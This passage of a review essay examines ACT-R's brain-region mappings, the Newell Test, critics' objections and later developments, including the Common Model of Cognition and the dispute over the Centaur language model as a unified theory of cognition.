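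That account of learning would help explain why the caudate was quiet by Day 5. Stocco and colleagues also cite later studies in which caudate activity fell with practice and rose with the number of mental steps in a task. The fall agrees with the algebra data, but the rise does not, because the caudate had responded about equally to algebra problems of different lengths. In *Distinct contributions of the caudate nucleus, rostral prefrontal cortex, and parietal cortex* (2012), Stocco, Lebiere and colleagues separated the moment when people interpret an instruction from the moments when they read it and carry it out. They linked interpretation to a network that included the caudate, so the production system was at most part of the explanation.

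Sibert, Hake and colleagues, including Lebiere, tested the idea of routing on a larger scale in *The Role of The Basal Ganglia in the Human Cognitive Architecture* (2021). They used scans of 200 people doing six tasks to compare three models. In the first, the basal ganglia act directly on the prefrontal cortex. In the second, the basal ganglia change how strongly other areas influence it. The third, which has both kinds of connection, fitted best in every task, even after the researchers corrected for its extra parameters.

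This fits the 2010 network, in which the basal ganglia route signals at first and act more directly after practice. However, Sibert and colleagues did not compare early and late practice. All three of their models assumed that the basal ganglia influence the prefrontal cortex, so comparing the models tests the form of that influence, not whether the basal ganglia run anything like production rules.

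The 50-millisecond cycle can also be checked against neuroscience. *Dynamic Behaviour of a Spiking Model of Action Selection* describes a simulation of the basal ganglia with settings based on neurological data. The simulation took 34 to 44 milliseconds to get from one simple action to the next, and 59 to 73 when an action had to route information between areas of the cortex. ACT-R's figure falls between the two ranges, but if all 17 rules before the radar model first presses the save key had to route information, the pause before that press would grow by 0.15 to 0.39 seconds.

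### Did the researchers choose the right regions?

By 2010, ACT-R researchers were using a standard set of small blocks of the brain for their predictions. *The Neural Correlates of Problem States* lists five, for hearing, vision, hand movements, declarative memory and the problem state (the later name for the imaginal buffer). It assigns these blocks to modules, whereas the 2004 diagram assigned regions to buffers. *Towards Pinpointing the Neural Correlates of ACT-R* describes the blocks as cubes about 12 millimetres wide that serve only as indicators of module activity. When a module is working, its block should be active, but other parts of the brain may be too.

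The researchers picked the blocks themselves, from the literature and their own experience, and adjusted them as new tasks came in, so they could have drifted towards places where ACT-R happened to do well. Work by Borst, Taatgen and colleagues shows how this might happen. They used a multitasking model to predict activity in four areas and were right about three. Activity in the fourth, the intraparietal sulcus, did not match the predictions for the problem state. They then changed the mapping so that activity there no longer depended on the problem state alone. The change may well be correct, but if modellers can revise the mapping whenever a prediction fails, the scans no longer constrain the theory.

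Borst, Nijboer and colleagues (2015), in *Using Data-Driven Model-Brain Mappings to Constrain Formal Models of Cognition*, accept that the original choice of brain regions was subjective, and use data to choose them instead. A computer converts a module's predicted activity into a BOLD curve and searches the whole brain for places where activity follows that curve. Because one bad model could lead the search to the wrong place, they relied on a 2013 analysis in which Borst and Anderson had combined five earlier experiments, on topics from memory for word pairs to algebra and multitasking.

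The search placed hearing, hand movements, memory and the problem state close to their original blocks, with centres between 9 and 22 millimetres away. It placed vision 41 millimetres from its original block, in a different part of the visual system. Memory and the problem state were hard to separate because both models' curves matched activity in the same part of the frontal lobe. Borst and Anderson separated them by finding where one explained the data better than the other, which placed memory in a frontal region and the problem state in a parietal one, as in the 2004 paper.

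Borst and colleagues then tested both sets of regions on two experiments not used in the search. This precaution matters because a model will naturally look good in regions chosen for matching it. The researchers also used a standard BOLD curve instead of fitting its shape to each region.

In the first experiment, people solved problems such as 4 $ 3, which means 4 + 3 + 2. The second was harder. Nineteen people kept a cursor on a moving dot, counted high tones, or judged whether each letter in a series matched the one two places back. They did these tasks singly and in pairs. The researchers had adjusted the algebra model to fit response times, but they took the multitasking model unchanged from an earlier pilot study. The table gives *R*², the share of the variation in the BOLD response that the predictions account for:

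| Module | Algebra, original regions | Algebra, data-driven regions | Multitasking, original regions | Multitasking, data-driven regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem state | .70 | .67 | .01 | .08 |
| Declarative memory | .84 | .82 | .21 | .26 |
| Right hand | .87 | .89 | .86 | .88 |
| Left hand | – | – | .47 | .49 |
| Vision | .69 | .93 | .03 | .08 |
| Hearing | – | – | .43 | .63 |

The multitasking model had predicted the main patterns in people's errors and response times, but it was wrong about the two modules closest to thinking, the problem state and declarative memory. It assumed that people keep both the running count and the latest letter in the problem state. Since that buffer holds one chunk, anyone counting tones while comparing letters would have to keep moving one item to declarative memory and fetching it back. Activity in the brain regions for both modules should therefore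 have jumped, but it fell. When people only counted tones, the problem state region hardly responded.

Borst and colleagues blame the task model. They suggest that participants may have kept the count by silently repeating it, which would not need the problem state. This explanation is more likely, because activity in the same parietal regions had matched the predictions well in algebra, and two versions of the region with centres 22 millimetres apart gave the same result for multitasking.

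But the scans cannot confirm this explanation, because a wrong mapping could produce the same mismatch. Activity in the parietal region might track something else that changes with the problem state in algebra but not in tone counting. Researchers could test this by preventing silent repetition, for example by having people say an unrelated word aloud while they count. If the mapping is right, the parietal response should then appear.

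Borst and colleagues reply to the charge of subjectivity that the data-driven regions did at least as well as the original ones and mostly lay near them, which they take as confirmation of the original choice. This result makes deliberate or accidental cherry-picking less likely, but it is weaker support for ACT-R itself, because the search started from ACT-R models and could only locate modules that those models already contained. The search also involved judgement, since the researchers discarded matching areas for hand movements that lay outside the known motor region.

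For vision, the old, subjective choice of region may have been better. In the multitasking experiment, the data-driven region responded to the moving dot but not to the letters, while the original region responded mainly to the letters. ACT-R's visual module identifies objects, so the original region suits it better. Borst and colleagues conclude that the architecture needs another module for spatial processing, which is the kind of guidance Anderson and his co-authors had hoped to get from imaging.

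More recent work often starts from the mapping. *An Integrated Computational Framework for the Neurobiology of Memory* (2023) builds on it to link the parts of declarative memory to brain circuits. *Cortex level connectivity between ACT-R modules during EEG-based n-back task* (2024) assigns each module to an area of cortex and uses electrical recordings from the scalp to estimate how information flows between them. If those assignments are wrong, the estimates describe connections between brain areas but not between ACT-R's modules.

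## Did the paper deliver a unified theory of cognition?

Anderson and colleagues called ACT-R an illustration, not the final answer, and acknowledged that its fate might be "just to point the way to a better conception of mind". They claimed only that their account of how the mind's parts work together contains "some fundamental truths".

In a 2003 exchange with critics, Anderson and Lebiere distinguished two senses of "unified". A theory can explain everything from a few basic principles, or it can explain how one brain produces many kinds of behaviour. They thought Newell aimed at both with Soar. Anderson had also looked for a few principles in ACT\*, his 1983 version, but he and Lebiere came to see that aim as an obstacle. They saw no more reason to explain hearing and hand control by the same principles than to explain breathing and digestion that way. The 2004 paper therefore does not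 offer a unified theory in the first sense, and critics can fairly judge it only on the second.

### The Newell Test

The 2003 exchange was about how to make that judgement. Newell had twice listed 13 things a theory of the mind should account for. Anderson and Lebiere reduced them to 12, suggested how to assess each one, and called the result the Newell Test. They applied it to ACT-R 5.0 and to "classical connectionism", the style of neural network modelling that began in the 1980s.

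They had first planned to give only ACT-R letter grades. When reviewers persuaded them to include a rival theory, they thought it improper to grade their own theory against someone else's, so they ranked how well each theory did on each criterion relative to its own performance on the others. Each theory had to receive one "best", four "better", two "mixed", four "worse" and one "worst". The grades therefore show where each theory needs work, but not which theory is ahead.

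| Criterion | What the theory should do | ACT-R | Classical connectionism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour | Learn almost any task, with human-like failures | Better | Mixed |
| Real-time performance | Work as fast as people do | Best | Worse |
| Adaptive behaviour | Produce behaviour that is useful in the real world | Better | Better |
| Vast knowledge | Cope with a very large store of knowledge | Mixed | Worse |
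| Dynamic behaviour | Deal with a changing, unpredictable environment | Better | Mixed |
| Knowledge integration | Make everyday inferences and analogies | Mixed | Worse |
| Natural language | Read a passage and answer questions on it | Worse | Better |
| Consciousness | Explain effects such as subliminal perception | Worse | Worse |
| Learning | Cover the range of human learning | Better | Better |
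| Development | Explain how abilities change in childhood | Worse | Better |
| Evolution | Relate to how the mind evolved | Worst | Worst |
| Brain | Match its parts to brain structures | Worse | Best |

ACT-R did best on real-time performance because its models specify how long each step takes. Undergraduates in the authors' classes were building models that predicted people's actual response times without adjusting any parameters. Language was a weak point, and the authors did not know whether the architecture could process sentences as fast as people do. They also listed gaps in perceptual recognition, mental imagery, emotion and motivation, and said nobody had built an ACT-R model of deductive reasoning.

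The two long demonstrations in the 2004 paper, the radar task and the algebra scans, bear mainly on real-time performance, dynamic behaviour, learning and the brain. ACT-R was already strong on the first three. The scans addressed the fourth, on which Anderson and Lebiere had marked ACT-R "worse", but the paper did little about language, development or evolution. It therefore offers a theory of how perception, memory, goals and action work together in fairly short tasks, which is much less than the whole of cognition.

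### What the critics found

Much of the argument concerned a model by Taatgen and Anderson of how children learn the English past tense. Given a verb, the model either retrieves its past tense from memory or copies the pattern of another verb, such as live–lived. Production compilation turns the copying into a general rule, which the model then applies too widely, producing forms like "gived". These errors fade as the correct forms gain activation. Only common verbs gain enough activation to stay irregular, so the model explains why irregular verbs tend to be common.

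Prasad Tadepalli, a computer scientist, asked how much of this explanation depended on ACT-R. Any system that learns from noisy examples needs more of them to learn an exception, so other theories would make the same prediction. Anderson and Lebiere agreed that people should ask this question more often, but replied that their model also did things most others did not, such as learning from realistic word frequencies without anyone correcting its mistakes.

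James McClelland, a leading connectionist, and three colleagues found a more specific fault. They pointed out that 59% of irregular past tenses end in *d* or *t*, as regular ones do. In a neural network, the connections that turn "like" into "liked" also help produce "kept". In the ACT-R model, a single production supplies each form, so an irregular verb gains nothing from resembling the regular ones. Anderson and Lebiere accepted the criticism. They thought a better account of speech sounds would solve the problem, but they had not yet combined one with the learning model. The objection is serious because it concerns the rule that only one production fires at a time, which the dual-task experiments had also failed to support.

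Other commentators objected that modellers put too much knowledge into ACT-R by hand. Paul Verschure, who was developing a rival architecture for robots, argued that a theory of the mind should explain where knowledge comes from. Anderson and Lebiere conceded that this was probably where ACT-R compared worst with connectionism. The radar model was a partial answer because it built its own task rules from instructions, though researchers had to simplify the instructions first.

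### Can an architecture be wrong?

Tadepalli complained more broadly that an architecture resembles a programming language. People can write good and bad programs in the same language, and a good program does not show that the language is true. Yingrui Yang and Selmer Bringsjord added that ACT-R's developers seemed to extend it whenever it met a serious challenge, which made it hard to see what could count against it.

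Anderson and Lebiere had anticipated this kind of complaint in the article the critics were answering, which listed things the architecture rules out. No ACT-R model can take less than 100 milliseconds to press a button in response to something it sees, or do mental addition and multiplication together as fast as either one alone. Tadepalli was not satisfied, because such limits still allow infinitely many models. Richard Young, a psychologist, saw a contradiction, because Anderson and Lebiere had also praised ACT-R for being able to compute anything a computer can, apart from memory limits and errors.

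Young proposed a better test, called compliancy. A compliant model adds a little task knowledge and lets the architecture determine most of the behaviour, so the architecture deserves the credit or blame for the result. In a non-compliant model, the modeller forces the behaviour, so success is weak evidence about the architecture. With a good architecture, tasks that people find easy should be easy to model, and tasks they struggle with should require forcing. Anderson and Lebiere called this an improvement on their own criterion, though Young had not worked out how to measure it.

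They were less interested in whether a theory was true or false. They quoted Herbert Simon, Newell's long-time collaborator, as wanting to know "how it is wrong and how it can be improved". In 2007 the cognitive scientist Richard Cooper gave that attitude a philosophical basis, using the work of the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that scientists protect the core of a research programme and revise the assumptions around it. Cooper argued that an architecture can be good science even if no single experiment can refute it, provided that its developers follow broadly Lakatosian principles. Critics should then ask whether the revisions lead to new predictions or only rescue old ones.

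ACT-R's record on this standard is mixed. Because of the constraint from the list-memory study, the radar model needed one fewer free parameter, which is the right kind of progress. But the 2005 explanation of the dual-task results came after the data and left the theory almost impossible to distinguish from its rivals.

### From ACT-R to a Common Model

Lebiere later took up the connectionists' challenge. In *SAL*, Jilk, Lebiere and colleagues (2008) joined ACT-R to Leabra, a neural architecture developed by co-author Randall O'Reilly. They argue that cognitive science needs several levels of description at once. Someone who knew only how water molecules behave would not expect waves, yet both descriptions of water are true. They report that even in early, simple tests, the combined system showed abilities that neither architecture had alone.

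Jilk and colleagues' history of ACT-R also helps to settle how far Lebiere was responsible for its connectionist side. They say that ACT-RN, the neural-network version he and Anderson built in 1993, had no practical use but had "a fundamental impact on the development of the architecture". ACT-R lost features that proved too hard to build from neural networks and gained mechanisms, such as partial matching, meant to imitate what networks do well. The simpler version that followed in 1998 was the basis for ACT-R 5.0. Lebiere and Anderson co-wrote this history, so it is first-hand evidence but not independent. ACT-RN also treated production rules as gates that open paths between memories, an idea reused in the 2010 model of the basal ganglia.

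The clearest continuation of the 2004 paper is the Common Model of Cognition, which Lebiere published in 2017 with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom under the name "a standard model of the mind". Laird works on Soar and Rosenbloom on a newer architecture called Sigma. The three set out what their architectures agreed on, and much of it is familiar from ACT-R 5.0:

- Separate modules for perception, movement, declarative memory and procedural memory work in parallel.
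- The modules exchange information through a limited working memory.
- Procedural memory selects one deliberate act per cycle, and a cycle takes about 50 milliseconds.
- Numerical quantities guide the use of symbols, and the system can learn everything in its long-term memories.

The Common Model leaves out ACT-R's particular equations. It also lets rules work in parallel within a cycle, as in Soar, so it keeps only a weaker form of the bottleneck.

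This influence is documented, since one of the 2004 authors carried the ideas into the new outline. Citation counts are a poorer guide to influence because many citations only credit the software. The agreement among the three architectures is also weaker evidence than it looks. Laird and Rosenbloom developed Soar with Newell, whose ideas also shaped ACT-R, so the architectures did not reach the same conclusions independently.

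In 2021 Stocco, Lebiere, Laird, Rosenbloom and others tested the Common Model on brain scans of 200 people doing seven kinds of task. The scans came from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection. The researchers matched each component of the model to a brain region and used the links between components to predict which regions influence which. They compared this network with six alternatives, three in which regions form a hierarchy and three in which one region acts as a hub for the rest. The Common Model fitted the data best in every task and overall.

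This is a stronger test than fitting ACT-R to one region at a time, because the competing networks were compared on the same data. But it shows only that the Common Model fit the data better than those six alternatives. fMRI is much too slow to detect a 50-millisecond cycle, and a good map of the connections does not show that the regions retrieve chunks or match rules.

### The dispute over Centaur

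In 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published a very different candidate for a unified theory in *Nature*. They took Meta's language model Llama and trained it further on about 10 million choices made by some 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They rewrote each experiment as text, and the resulting model, Centaur, predicts what the participant will do next. They argue that a first step towards a unified theory is a single model that can predict behaviour in many kinds of task, since most existing models handle only one.

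For participants left out of its training data, Centaur predicted choices better than both the original Llama and the specialised psychological models chosen for comparison. It also did well when a task had a different story or structure, or came from a new domain. To show how such a model could help theorists, its developers used Centaur to find predictable choices that a simpler model of decision-making had missed, and then improved the simpler model.

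In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), including Lebiere, reply that Centaur leads away from a unified theory. They praise the data set, but argue that a theory of cognition has to specify the mechanisms that produce behaviour, and that Centaur specifies none. They also argue that a theory should rule out some results. ACT-R, for example, does not allow an unused memory to become easier to recall over time. Orr and colleagues say that Centaur could learn that pattern as readily as the real one if the data contained it.

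They ask what anyone would learn if Centaur's predictions failed. The fault could lie in the training data, the training method, the network's design or any of its 70 billion parameters. Young had raised the same question of credit and blame about ACT-R, but its supporters face a milder form of the problem. When the multitasking scans contradicted their predictions, Borst and colleagues blamed the task model and kept the architecture, but they could name the assumption they thought was wrong and say what people might have done instead.

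Binz's team had also written that Centaur was the first model to satisfy most of the criteria of the Newell Test. Orr and colleagues separate the network, which can learn almost anything during training, from the finished Centaur, which no longer learns. They give the finished model a clear "yes" only for using vast knowledge, coping with the unexpected and using language, and they add that coping with the unexpected is hard to judge. This use of the test fits poorly with what Anderson and Lebiere said when they introduced the test in 2003, which was that it was not a way to declare a theory a success or failure. Orr and colleagues also did not grade ACT-R, so their grades do not show that it now does better.

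Orr and colleagues point out that Centaur has 7,000 parameters for every choice in the data. They also say that the model is 14 million times bigger than the data when both are measured in bits, but their own figures give a ratio of about 22,000. In any case, most of what those parameters encode came from Llama's earlier training on text, and Binz's team tested Centaur on people whose choices were not in its training data.

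The objection about brain data is more convincing. Binz's team fitted a separate statistical model for each person and brain region, and reported that Centaur's internal states predicted brain activity better after the extra training. Orr and colleagues argue that the result shows the internal states contain information about the task, but not that Centaur works like a brain. ACT-R researchers made a riskier claim in their imaging studies, because they specified in advance what each region was doing.

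Orr and colleagues also complain that the comparison included no models built in a cognitive architecture. That is a real gap, but the data are public, and Orr and colleagues offer no ACT-R predictions of their own. Several of them, including Lebiere, Ritter and Stocco, have spent years developing or using ACT-R, so they have a stake in how it is judged.

Researchers outside that group have raised related doubts. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found in 2025 that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people manage about seven. In the same year, Namazova and colleagues reported that Centaur predicts a person's next choice well when given that person's earlier choices, but behaves differently from people when it generates a whole session itself. Both results support the view that accurate prediction within the data is not enough to make Centaur a model of the mind.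 They do not show that ACT-R would do better on the same 160 experiments.

Other researchers have tried to combine the two approaches. In 2024 Siyu Wu, Ritter and colleagues built LLM-ACTR, which uses an ACT-R model of people making decisions about a manufacturing process. They converted records of the model's decision-making into numbers and used them to train extra layers in a language model. The resulting system predicted decisions in the task better than language models that only reasoned step by step in text. LLM-ACTR draws on one part of the 2004 theory, the production system, which selects between competing rules using learned utilities.
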